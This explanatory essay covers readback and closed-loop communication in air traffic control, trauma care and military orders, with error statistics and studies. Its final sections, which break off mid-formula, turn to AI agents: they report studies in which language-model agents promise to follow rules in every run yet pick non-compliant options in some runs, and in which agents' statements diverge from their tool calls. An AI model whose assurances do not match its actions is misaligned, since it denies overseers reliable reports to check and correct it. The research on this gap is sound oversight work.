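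A pilot may also answer with a bare "roger", which means only that the message arrived. If Lufthansa 400's pilot had said "roger" while thinking of 380, the controller would have had no number to compare. US guidance allows a bare "roger", since the official manual for pilots only suggests reading back the numbers in altitude assignments. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order requires controllers to check the readbacks they get, according to *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), which also describes the manual's guidance. A crowded frequency often leaves no time for more than a "roger".

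A correct readback can be followed by the wrong action. Suppose Lufthansa 400's pilot says "three seven zero" but, out of habit or distraction, leaves the altitude knob at 380, where a colleague had set it in advance. The controller has heard the right words and has no reason to speak up. The radar display will show the mistake only when the aircraft passes 370. Volpe National Transportation Systems Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, which covers more than 48 hours of recordings from twelve towers, has a category for errors like this. Its examples are a pilot who dials the wrong radio frequency and a controller who sends a pilot to the wrong runway. In the runway example, the pilot can read back the instruction perfectly, because a readback only tests whether the pilot heard what the controller said.

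A correct readback can even come from the wrong aircraft. In the tower recordings, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and the farther one accepted a landing clearance meant for the closer one. The similar flight numbers and the aircraft's positions made the mix-up easy. The closer aircraft landed without incident.

### Error rates in three tape studies

Cardosi had a former controller and two pilots go through 48 hours of recordings (49 according to the report's abstract) from ten US towers, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. Leaving out greetings, questions and the like, they found 8,444 substantive messages, such as takeoff clearances and taxi instructions. Pilots answered 28% with a full readback, 37% with a partial one, 27% with an acknowledgement such as "roger", and 7% with only a microphone click.

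The analysts counted a readback error when the pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said. They found 19 errors, or one for every 440 messages. That is 0.35% or 0.45% of readbacks, depending on which of the report's two inconsistent totals is right. Seven errors involved taxi instructions, and in five the pilot confused the left and right runways of the same number.

The count depended on judgement. One pilot who had just landed on runway 29 right was told to cross 29 left, but read back 29 right. The analysts left this out of the count because the aircraft was already on 29 right, so they treated the readback as a slip of the tongue.

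In a study for the FAA, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) analysed 52 hours of approach and departure traffic from five of the busiest US facilities. They found errors in 6.2% of readbacks, using a strict definition of error. For example, they counted an error when a pilot answered "turn left heading two one zero" with "two one zero", because the pilot had omitted the word "heading". Omissions made up 64% of the errors. Under a looser standard that accepted some shortened numbers and missing words, the error rate was 1.3%.

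The same three researchers then studied 51 hours of *en route* traffic, which is traffic between airports, from five control centres. Only 29% of readbacks repeated everything. Another 67% had omissions but no other error, and nearly all lacked just a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. The remaining 4.0% had a wrong or transposed element. This figure includes some harmless slang, such as "nineteen zip" for the frequency 119.0, although Prinzo and colleagues point out that other pilots on the frequency might not understand it.

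| | Towers (1994) | Approach and departure (2006) | En route (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 48 hours, 10 towers | 52 hours, 5 facilities | 51 hours, 5 centres |
| Messages analysed | 8,444 | 12,148 | 4,261 |
| Messages read back in full or in part | 65% | 91% | 89% |
| Readbacks with an error | Under 1% | 6.2% (1.3% by the looser standard) | 4.0%, plus 67% with omissions only |
| Errors corrected by controllers | 12 of 19 | 58 of 723 | – |

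The rates therefore can't show whether pilots became less accurate between 1994 and 2009, or whether they make more mistakes in one phase of flight than another. The share of readbacks with wrong content, as opposed to missing words, is somewhere between a few per thousand and a few per hundred, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

### Longer messages

Pilots have to hold an instruction in memory while they read it back, so longer messages should lead to more errors. In the approach and departure recordings, Prinzo and colleagues counted the topics in each message, such as heading, altitude or speed. Readbacks had errors 3.8% of the time after a message with one topic, 6.1% after two, 8.5% after three and 25.7% after four.

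Some increase in errors is inevitable, because a longer message gives the pilot more to get wrong. If each topic independently carried the 3.8% risk of a one-topic message, the error rates for two, three and four topics would be 7.5%, 11.1% and 14.5%. The observed rates for two and three topics were lower than this, so the risk per topic was, if anything, slightly lower than in a one-topic message. The observed rate was much higher than predicted only for four topics. This fits the 2009 report's advice to put no more than three topics in a transmission.

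The approach and departure study also scored the amount of information in each message. "Descend and maintain three thousand five hundred" gets six points, because the scoring counts the numbers and the words around them separately. Pilots made errors in reading back 2% to 6% of messages with 2 to 9 points, and over 30% of those with 16 or more. But most of these errors were omissions, and a pilot with more words to repeat can leave out more of them without misunderstanding anything. In the en route recordings, higher scores went with more omissions but had no statistically significant effect on wrong content, while the number of topics affected both.

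The effect of message length also depended on the phase of flight, appearing during approaches, when crews are busiest, but not during departures. At the towers, Cardosi found little effect of length and no errors in the readbacks of the longest messages. Many long tower instructions follow a standard pattern, so a pilot who knows the airport can predict most of the content. This becomes a hazard when the controller departs from the pattern.

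### How many errors controllers catch

Tower controllers corrected 12 of the 19 readback errors, or 63%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Helmke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which en route controllers caught 90% of errors and radar approach controllers 50%.

In the 2006 study, controllers corrected only 8% of readback errors. This surprised Prinzo and colleagues, but they suggest that controllers notice many errors and decide to let them go. People who have sat beside controllers report hearing them whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback. A controller who hears "seventy knots" instead of "one seven zero knots" knows that an airliner can't fly that slowly, and another transmission would take up time on a crowded frequency.

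The breakdown supports this explanation. Controllers corrected fewer than 2% of omissions but 30% of the cases where a pilot read back a wrong number. But they left the other 70% of wrong numbers uncorrected, and a wrong number can send an aircraft to the wrong altitude.

None of these figures is strictly a detection rate, because a controller who misses an error sounds the same on tape as one who notices it and stays silent. The seven "missed" errors at the towers have the same ambiguity, though that study counted fewer trivial errors. Controllers also know things that aren't on the tape, such as the aircraft's position and altitude, and may prefer to wait and see what the aircraft does.

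### What the tapes leave out

Voice recordings don't show whether a pilot carried out an instruction correctly. If a pilot reads back 370 and then selects 380, the recording contains a correct exchange unless the controller notices the altitude and calls again. Cardosi analysed recordings one hour at a time and didn't follow flights from one frequency to the next, so the analysis would also miss a mistake that surfaced after the aircraft had moved on. The error rates above measure misspoken readbacks, and the rate at which crews do the wrong thing could be higher or lower.

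Samples of this size are also far too small to measure how often serious consequences occur. In a European sample cited by Helmke and colleagues, 2.4 communication errors per million instructions led to an incident. At that rate, the expected number of incidents in 8,444 messages is 0.02.

The recordings also can't show how many errors pilots make when they don't read back. Tower pilots answered 34% of messages, about 2,900, with "roger", a click or something similar. If they misheard as often as the pilots who read back, they misheard about ten of those messages with no sign of it on the tape. The real number may be smaller, because pilots mostly skipped the readback after short messages. They read back 8% of messages with one piece of information and 75% of those with five.

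This difference also rules out a simple comparison of messages with and without a readback. The twelve corrections at the towers, about one for every four hours of recording, are direct evidence that readback catches mistakes. To find out how many wrong actions it prevents, researchers would have to compare similar crews who do and don't use it, as others have tried to do with medical teams.

### Replies by data link

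Controllers can also send some instructions as text, over a *data link*. This is common over oceans and at cruising altitude, where a few seconds' delay matters less. A message such as "CLIMB TO FL370" appears on a cockpit screen, and the crew selects one of a few standard replies:

- **WILCO**, short for "will comply", means that the crew accepts the instruction and will carry it out.
- **UNABLE** means that the crew can't comply, so the previous clearance remains in force.
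- **STANDBY** means that the crew has the message but hasn't decided yet. The exchange stays open until the crew sends another answer.

Each reply carries the reference number of the message it answers, so the controller's system can match the two and show which instructions still need a reply. A spoken "roger" doesn't show whether the pilot has agreed to an instruction or only heard it, and on a busy frequency it may be unclear which message it answers.

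None of the three replies repeats the altitude, and pilots don't normally have to read data-link messages back by voice. A readback mainly guards against mishearing and forgetting. With text, the equipment can detect transmission errors, and the crew can look at the message again. But a WILCO is weaker evidence than a readback that the pilot read the message correctly, because a pilot who misreads 370 as 380 can still send WILCO, and the controller would get no hint of the mistake.

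Cardosi expected data link to eliminate many mix-ups of call signs, but not errors in which a controller sends an instruction to the wrong aircraft. Prinzo and colleagues recommended data link for complicated route clearances, which could go straight to the navigation display for the crew to accept, reject or negotiate. The crew then wouldn't have to type in a long list of waypoints, which is another source of error.

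### The altitude selected in the cockpit

In some airspace, controllers can see the altitude that the crew has set on the autopilot panel. The aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar signals, transmits this *selected altitude* along with the actual altitude. The controller's screen shows the selected altitude next to the aircraft's symbol, and software can compare it with the cleared altitude that the controller has entered.

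If Lufthansa 400's crew has selected 380 after a clearance to 370, the controller can see the discrepancy on the display while the aircraft is still far below both levels. The discrepancy shows whether the pilot misheard the clearance, answered "roger" or read it back correctly and then turned the knob too far, so the display is a check on all three failures described above, at least for altitude. This check comes later than the hearback but usually well before the aircraft reaches the wrong level.

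The crew needs a few seconds to set the new altitude, so a mismatch between the selected and cleared altitudes straight after the clearance is weak evidence of an error. A match doesn't prove that the aircraft will level off at the right height. A pilot who is flying by hand may not follow the selected altitude, and an autopilot in the wrong mode may not stop at it. Below the flight levels, where crews set their altimeters to the local air pressure, a wrong pressure setting can put the aircraft hundreds of feet from its cleared altitude even when the selected altitude is correct. And if the controller cleared the aircraft to the wrong level and entered the same level in the system, the selected and cleared altitudes will still match.

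The selected altitude is still much better evidence than the pilot's words, because it is the value the autopilot will normally use. Many other instructions, such as a taxi route or a request to keep another aircraft in sight, have no equivalent setting.

### Automatic checks on readbacks

Since controllers miss some errors, engineers have tried to build software that monitors both the controller and the pilot and raises an alarm when it detects an error. Comparing the words directly doesn't work well because, as Helmke and colleagues point out, "nineteen eight" and "one one nine decimal eight" are the same radio frequency, and pilots often leave out units. Their design converts each transmission into a call sign, a type of command and a value, and compares those.

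The system also has to allow for the controller's hearback. In their design, a suspected error first shows as a yellow light, which turns red only if the controller hasn't corrected the pilot after some seconds. It is harder to handle cases where the controller confirms the wrong readback. In one of their examples, a pilot asks to fly to a waypoint called AKI, gets a clearance to AKC, and reads back AKI. The controller answers "roger" and "AKI". The controller may have changed the clearance on purpose or misheard, so the system keeps the warning on.

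Helmke and colleagues aimed to detect at least 50 of every 100 readback errors, with at least 90 of every 100 alarms being correct. They feared that controllers would start to ignore a system with more false alarms. The target sounds modest, but it is very demanding because errors are rare. Let *p* be the share of readbacks with an error, *d* the share of errors that the system detects, and *f* the share of correct readbacks that wrongly trigger an alarm. Then

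share of alarms that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 10,000 readbacks contain 100 errors, *p* is 1%, and a system that detects half of the errors raises 50 correct alarms. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, it can raise only about 56 in total. That allows about 6 false alarms among the 9,900 correct readbacks, so the system must leave more than 99.9% of them unflagged. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of them, it would raise 99 false alarms, and only a third of all alarms would be correct. At the towers' error rate of about 0.35%, it could raise only 2 false alarms in 10,000 readbacks and still meet the 90% target.

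According to Helmke and colleagues, an earlier tower system for detecting readback errors would have flagged one in ten readbacks in a setting where about 2% had errors. Even if it had caught every error, at least four out of five alarms would have been false.

Language models have made comparing readbacks with instructions more accurate. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small trained classifier with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. The classifier suggests a label for each instruction and its readback, and the language model then identifies and compares the details in both, with the help of similar examples. The labels are correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard and unknown, the last for exchanges that aren't readbacks. On 1,140 test pairs, SCOPE chose the right label 91% of the time, compared with 87% for a classifier alone and 26% for hand-written rules.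 In one case, the classifier accepted "turn right 30" as a readback of "turn right heading 330", and the language model caught the error.

The test was easier than real traffic in two ways. Trained controllers had transcribed the recordings, so the system didn't have to process noisy audio. And because real errors are scarce, Deng and colleagues made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. Faulty readbacks made up 44% of the test pairs, many times their share in real traffic by any of the narrower definitions. In the example with 10,000 readbacks, a system that detected 91 of the 100 errors but wrongly flagged 3% of correct readbacks would raise 297 false alarms, and fewer than one in four of its alarms would be correct.

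SCOPE also proposes a corrected readback, and did so successfully for 97% of the faulty ones. This step is fairly easy once the system has flagged an error, because it only has to repeat the controller's instruction with the call sign moved to the end.

Working from audio is harder. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a model that takes in sound directly and tested it on real recordings of Czech air traffic. It got 16.7% of words wrong, though it almost always identified whether the controller or the pilot was speaking. In a separate test on 56 transcripts, it extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21. Chung blames inconsistent labels for much of this. For example, the model lost credit for marking "one four knots" as the value when the label was "at one four knots".

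Chung demonstrates the readback check itself on two exchanges. In one, the controller clears an aircraft to descend to flight level 110, the pilot reads back 130, and the system detects the mismatch. In the other, it correctly accepts a readback that omits the airline's name. Two examples are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and a misheard digit in the transcript would look the same as a pilot's error. Typed instructions, including those to an AI agent, avoid transcription errors, but a checker would still have to keep false alarms rare wherever most readbacks are correct.

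## Closed-loop communication in medical and command teams

In a trauma room, the team leader usually gives orders aloud. Suppose the leader tells a nurse, "Anna, give 100 milligrams of ketamine, intramuscular." Anna answers, "100 milligrams of ketamine, intramuscular", and the leader says, "Correct." This exchange of order, readback and confirmation is *closed-loop communication*. In aviation, by contrast, a controller who hears a correct readback often says nothing, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller checked it or missed it. The leader's "Correct" at least shows Anna that the leader heard her answer.

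Hospitals use a similar procedure for telephone orders. The *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory*, a bulletin on medical errors, describes a US safety goal under which the person taking the order writes it down or enters it into a computer, reads it back and gets confirmation. Reading back from the written order also checks the text that the next nurse will work from.

### Order heard and order done

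Anna's readback shows that she heard the order, but the patient has not yet had the ketamine. The leader needs a second message, such as "ketamine given", to know when that has happened. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, therefore count up to five steps in a loop, which can include a report that the task is done and a reply to it. In one of their examples, a nurse tells the anaesthesiologist, "Ok, so then, Cefotaxim administered" (cefotaxime is an antibiotic). They consider this report as important to the team as the readback of the order. Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, likewise recommend that the receiver confirm both the order and its completion.

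The two messages guard against different failures. If Anna misheard 100 as 200, a readback before the injection lets the leader correct her in time. If she repeats the dose only after the injection, the leader learns of the error too late to prevent it. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of orders at a US trauma centre, including the timing of 60 repetitions. Of these, 34 (57%) came after the team had given the drug or blood. The researchers never saw a nurse both repeat an order beforehand and report afterwards that it was done.

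Reporting that a task is done matters less if everyone can see the result. In *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care*, players usually confirmed each other's requests but didn't always report that they had finished, perhaps because the game kept completed tasks on the screen. An injected drug leaves little to see, so without a report another nurse might give a second dose.

### How often teams close the loop

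In the trauma centre study, a medical student stood within five feet of the leader and recorded 186 orders between February 2020 and December 2021. Nurses repeated 111 of 151 drug orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. For *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2017), El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues had two reviewers watch videos of 89 emergencies with injured children. The reviewers found closed loops for 101 of 387 orders. Fornander and colleagues filmed four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital and coded everything the staff said.

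| Study | What counted as a closed loop | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Someone audibly repeated the order | 74% of drug orders, 62% of blood orders |
| El-Shafy and colleagues | The leader addressed an audible order to a team member, who repeated it, and the leader acknowledged the reply | 26% of orders |
| Fornander and colleagues | At least two of the five steps, with a bare "yes" not counting as a readback | 3.6% of utterances in real cases, 7.7% in simulations |

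The definitions probably account for much of the gap between 74% and 26%, and Ryan and colleagues concede that a stricter one would have lowered their figure. The Swedish percentages can't be compared with the others because they are shares of all speech, including questions and remarks that needed no readback. Within the Swedish data, closed loops were about twice as common in simulations. The simulated cases may have involved more tasks, or the staff may have been more careful during training. Most confirmations in these recordings were just "yes" or "OK".

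A team can also close the loop on an inadequate order. Ryan and colleagues called a drug order complete if it included the name, dose and route, and only 23 of 163 did. None of the 21 blood orders specified both the product and the blood type, and 11 specified neither. Before the study, an incomplete verbal order at the hospital had led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive blood, a mismatch that can endanger later pregnancies. If a nurse answers "Hang a unit of blood" with "Hanging a unit of blood", the leader still doesn't know which blood the nurse will fetch. "One unit of packed cells, O negative" would be a better answer, because it tells the leader how the nurse understood the order, so the leader can correct a misunderstanding.

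### Information retained

*Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) tested whether readback helps the receiver remember. In 88 simulations, the researchers gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants items of information about a patient. A crisis then forced the staff to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers recorded how the anaesthetist responded each time someone mentioned an item, and whether the anaesthetist knew the item later. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times more likely to know items they had read back, and 3.16 times more likely to know items they had answered in some other way, than items to which they had given no spoken response.

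These figures are probably odds ratios, because a probability can't rise by a factor of 8.27 unless it starts below about 12%. If anaesthetists knew half of the items they hadn't responded to, odds ratios of this size would mean they knew 76% of the items they had answered and 89% of those they had read back.

Although this was a simulation, the study did not randomly assign which items the anaesthetists read back. They presumably repeated the items that struck them as important, which they would have remembered better anyway. Comparing read-backs with other spoken responses partly corrects for this, since an anaesthetist who says "okay" has also noticed the item.

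A more recent trial, *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover*, introduced a structured scheme for ambulance crews handing over children to an emergency department. Fifteen minutes after a handover, physicians remembered an average of 7.6 key items before the scheme began and 8.9 in the final phase. The scheme includes readback but also prescribes the content and order of the handover, so readback may explain little of the improvement.

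### Errors caught

The evidence that readback exposes mishearings is more direct. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratories at three US healthcare organisations asked the recipients of urgent test results to repeat them. Staff detected and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls, or one in about 28 calls. Asking for the repetition and listening to it took 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes per corrected error.

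This study had no control group, but that doesn't undermine its finding that readback revealed 29 results the recipients had got wrong. A control group would have helped to show how many of these errors someone would have noticed later, for instance when the printed result arrived. The count also omits any wrong readback that the caller missed, as also happens in air traffic control.

### Speed, and what explains it

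Orders with a closed loop get done sooner. In the videos of injured children, an order took 3.85 minutes on average, and the hazard ratio for completion was 3.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 5.3. This means that, of the orders still outstanding at a given moment, those with a closed loop were about 3.6 times as likely as the others to be completed in the next moment. El-Shafy and colleagues describe this as completion "3.6 times sooner", but the average wait would differ by exactly that factor only if the completion rates stayed constant over time.

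The loop needn't have caused the difference. A nurse standing next to the drug cabinet with both hands free is likely to answer the leader and fetch the drug immediately, while a nurse pressing on a wound may do neither. The nurse's availability could explain both the reply and the speed, even if repeating the order had no effect.

In some cases, the loop may have been closed because the task was done quickly. More than half of the repetitions that Ryan and colleagues timed came after the drug or blood had been given, so nurses in the children's videos may also have closed some loops after doing the job.

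The comparison between closed and open loops is also almost a comparison between orders addressed to a particular person and orders called out to the room. Leaders named a receiver for only 126 of the 387 orders, and only these could count as closed, so 261 of the 286 open orders had no named receiver. A nurse who hears "Anna, ketamine" knows whose job it is, which could speed things up without any readback.

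The kind of order matters too, because drawing up a drug may take less time than placing a line in a vein, but it can't explain the whole difference. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a systematic review by Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues (2025), reports that the difference also appeared separately among orders for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests, though not among orders for intravenous fluids.

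The review includes two more relevant studies. In 16 simulated trauma cases, Härgestam and colleagues found that teams whose leader used closed loops were more likely to decide on surgery within 15 minutes. The hazard ratio was 3.88, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 14.69, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Wolfgang and colleagues studied *call-outs*, in which the leader announces information to the whole team, in 46 real emergencies with children. Teamwork scores were higher when the leader made a call-out, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for some leaders appearing several times. The scores may have differed because good leaders both make more call-outs and run better teams.

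Aaberg and colleagues describe the results as the leader's "impact" on the team, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because all eight studies they found were observational. To test whether closed loops save time, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to use them or not, and ideally have both groups address every order to a named person.

### A randomised trial with a simulated dog

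Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, randomly assigned teams to train with or without a blindfolded leader. Forty staff at a British veterinary hospital formed ten teams of four, and each team went through four simulated resuscitations of a dog. In six teams, the leader wore a blindfold during the third simulation and so had to rely on speech. In the fourth simulation, with the blindfold off, these teams completed a median of 9.5 closed loops, compared with 6.5 in the control teams (p = 0.03). Before the blindfold, the medians had been 5.5 and 5, respectively.

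The result is fairly good evidence that the exercise makes teams use the technique more, at least in the next simulation. It can't show that the extra loops would help a patient, because the monitor displayed no heartbeat throughout, whatever the team did. The times to the first chest compression and first breath didn't differ significantly between the groups. But teams in the fourth simulation began compressions within about six seconds on average, so better communication could hardly have saved any time.

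Of the 33 people who answered the survey before the training, 30 said they knew what closed-loop communication was, but only four correctly described its three parts. Five thought it meant asking yes-or-no questions. Hospital staff told to "close the loop" may therefore do different things.

### Harm to patients

Only one study in the systematic review measured deaths. Maiga and colleagues scored the teamwork of trauma teams treating 441 adults with low blood pressure at 19 US centres. Teams with better leadership and communication moved patients to the next phase of care faster, but no part of the score was associated with deaths in hospital. This is weak evidence against closed loops, because they were only one of many items in the score and a patient's injuries affect survival far more than the wording of an order does.

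Harm from a misunderstood order may be too rare for studies of this size to detect. Ryan and colleagues worked at a centre that handles about 4,000 trauma activations a year. None of the observed blood orders was complete, yet the hospital recorded no further seriously harmful event in its trauma room during the study. A trial that counted only such events would need a huge number of patients. Counting intercepted errors, as Barenfanger and colleagues did, is much more practical, but it doesn't show how many of the 29 wrong results would have hurt anyone.

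### Knowing the purpose of an order

*Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the readback as a way for recipients to acknowledge that they have correctly understood a message. Understanding a dose or a test result mostly means having the right number, but understanding other instructions can involve much more. In a case from the *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory*, a patient received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it is a penicillin derivative and the treatment stopped, presumably because of an allergy. The patient was not harmed. A correct readback of "Zosyn" would not have prevented this, because catching the problem required comparing the order with what the hospital knew about the patient.

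Knowing an order's purpose matters most when circumstances change after the order is given. Suppose a company commander is told to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river, and the enemy then finds a ford two kilometres upstream. A commander who can repeat "hold the bridge" word for word may still stay there while the enemy crosses at the ford. Likewise, an agent can repeat "Don't touch the billing folder" without connecting it to tonight's release, and then change a shared file that the billing code depends on.

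Military orders often include a statement of the *commander's intent*, which explains the goal and the reason for it so that subordinates can adapt if the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this works in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the next level up and worked with the battalion's staff to write a detailed order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then used it to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

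This kind of presentation is called a *backbrief*. The subordinate explains how they will carry out the order, which reveals more than repeating it would. To write a plan for the bridge, the company commander has to decide where to put the troops and when to move them, and the battalion commander can see whether the plan puts them on the wrong bank. But a plan mainly covers what the two officers expect to happen.

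After reading the orders, Shattuck and Woods invented two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its mission, though it could still serve the battalion commander's larger goal. In the other, the company succeeded sooner than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander first said what the company commanders should do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether the answers matched.

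Sixteen company commanders each faced two situations, giving 32 cases, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 (53%) as a match. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander felt that the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches of 32, or 34%.

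The stricter figure may underrate some of the officers. A decision can differ from the battalion commander's and still serve the same goal, as may be true of the three answers along the right lines. Not every mismatch came from a failure to grasp the purpose. One company commander chose a manoeuvre that couldn't be completed in the time available, and a few wanted more information before they would act. But others stuck to their assigned mission even though an event nearby had put the larger goal at risk, which is the mistake the officer at the bridge made. The successful company commanders specifically referred to the statement of intent as they reasoned, and the unsuccessful ones generally didn't.

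All the company commanders had given a backbrief, so the experiment can't show whether backbriefs help. Agreement might have been even lower without them. The experiment does show that an officer can present a plan to the commander and still, when the plan no longer fits, decide on something the commander didn't want. The 34% is a rough estimate because only four battalions took part. Both situations were also designed so that following the written plan wouldn't be enough.

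Such situations may not be unusual, though. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that guided them through a problem. In 78% of cases, the correct path to the solution departed from the planned one. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, where operators erred either by following the rules by rote when circumstances called for something else or by improvising without the knowledge they needed to reach the goal.

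The experiment's procedure would check whether the purpose was understood better than a readback does. Before the operation, the battalion commander could ask, "What will you do if the enemy finds a ford?" and compare the answer with their own. This takes longer than hearing "hold the bridge" repeated, and the commander can ask only about events that someone has anticipated.

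## What an agent's own acknowledgement proves

Readback is one of the ways people check each other's understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding*. The speaker and listener try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. Silence isn't enough, because a listener who misheard may be silent too. People look for positive evidence of understanding, and some kinds are better than others.

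### From a nod to a repetition

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, drew on a large collection of recorded British conversations. They describe five main types of evidence, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. **Continued attention.** The listener keeps looking at the speaker.
2. **A relevant next contribution.** The listener answers the question, for example.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The listener nods or says "uh huh".
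4. **Demonstration.** The listener shows what they understood, for example with a paraphrase.
5. **Display.** The listener repeats the speaker's words.

In Clark and Schaefer's terms, an agent's "understood" is an acknowledgement, and a verbatim readback is a display. Their ranking of repetition above paraphrase may seem odd, since people can repeat a sentence they don't understand. Clark and Schaefer point out that a repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood. Repetition is common for telephone numbers and book codes, where understanding the words takes little more than hearing them correctly.

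If an agent repeats "Don't touch the billing folder" word for word, that proves little more than a logged model request does, which is that the instruction was in the model's context. A paraphrase such as "I'll leave everything in `billing/` alone, including the tests" is better evidence, because the model had to decide whether the instruction covered the tests, which the original wording left open.

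The ranking also undervalues actions. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a listener can respond to "Please pass the horseradish" by saying "Okay" or by passing it. The ranking puts passing it, which is a relevant next contribution, below "Okay", but it is surely stronger evidence to the person who asked. A next contribution can also expose a misunderstanding that an "uh huh" would hide. In one recording, a speaker asked who "evaluates" a property and was told that the building society's surveyor does. The speaker had meant to ask who decides the asking price, and could now correct the misunderstanding.

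An agent's next action is useful evidence that it has taken up a change of instructions only if the agent would have acted differently under the old ones. For example, if an agent is told to leave billing files alone and then skips one it had planned to convert, that is better evidence than any acknowledgement. From weakest to strongest, the evidence is roughly a reply of "understood", a verbatim repetition of the new instruction, a paraphrase of it, and an action that follows the new instruction where the old one required something else.

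When a person says "yes" to an instruction, that is some evidence they understood it, because people who haven't understood often say so. In the recordings, a man who didn't catch "how much does Norman get off" said "pardon". An agent's "understood" is equally good evidence only if agents that are going to miss the change tend to reply differently.

### The likelihood ratio of a reply

Let U mean that an agent takes up an update, N that it doesn't, and R that it gives a particular reply. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each outcome after the reply:

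P(U | R) = P(R | U) × P(U) / P(R)

P(N | R) = P(R | N) × P(N) / P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(R):

P(U | R) / P(N | R) = [P(U) / P(N)] × [P(R | U) / P(R | N)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds of uptake once the overseer has seen the reply. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much the reply should change the overseer's estimate. If every agent replies "understood", both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the reply leaves the odds unchanged.

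In an invented example, a user sends the billing instruction in 100 runs. The agent takes it up in 80 and fails to in 20, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. The agent replies "understood" in all 100 runs, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after the reply. The user then asks the agent which files it will leave alone and what it will do about the formatter. It answers correctly in 76 of the 80 runs where it takes up the instruction, and in 8 of the other 20.

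A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the odds from 4 to 9.5 and the probability from 80% to about 90%. Out of 100 agents, 4 that take up the rule and 12 that don't would answer wrongly, so a wrong answer lowers the probability from 80% to 25%. The question is therefore useful mainly when the answer is wrong. Asking it again would add little, since an agent that answered correctly the first time will probably do so again whether or not it is going to follow the rule.

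### Promises from every model

Language models sometimes give a reply that is equally likely whether or not it is true, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. Then they gave it a workplace scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, had it choose among several options, and pushed back on its choice.

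Another language model rated the agent's initial commitment to the rules 4 or 5 on a 1-to-5 scale in all 5,760 runs, across three open-weight models and four conditions. In the baseline condition, GLM-5.3-Flash still ended up with a non-compliant option in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma4-31B in 2.9%.

Most of these promises were kept. But GLM made the same promise in the runs where it went on to break the rules, so hearing it would not change the estimate of an overseer who already knew that GLM complies 93.8% of the time.

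The agents' promises also didn't reflect a real change in behaviour. In the baseline condition, the agents had a description of themselves as careful about compliance and three memories of resisting pressure. When Kang and colleagues removed these, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but it still promised to comply every time. An operator who had forgotten to load the description and memories couldn't have discovered the mistake by asking the agent whether it would comply.

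Kang and colleagues note that their question produced almost no variation in the answers, and that a more specific one, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for the scenario, might work better. They didn't test this. The three models' average ratings, from 4.90 for GLM to 4.98 for Gemma, do follow the same order as their compliance, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

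The 3% to 6% rate of broken promises isn't an estimate of how often agents fail to apply an update, because these agents promised to respect rules in general before they had seen the scenario, and they chose from a list of options instead of calling tools.

### Fifty files and a shortcut

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what agents said with their tool calls. The main task was to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but the agents also had a tool that could process them in a batch. Shin defines the compliance gap as

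CG = VCR − ACR

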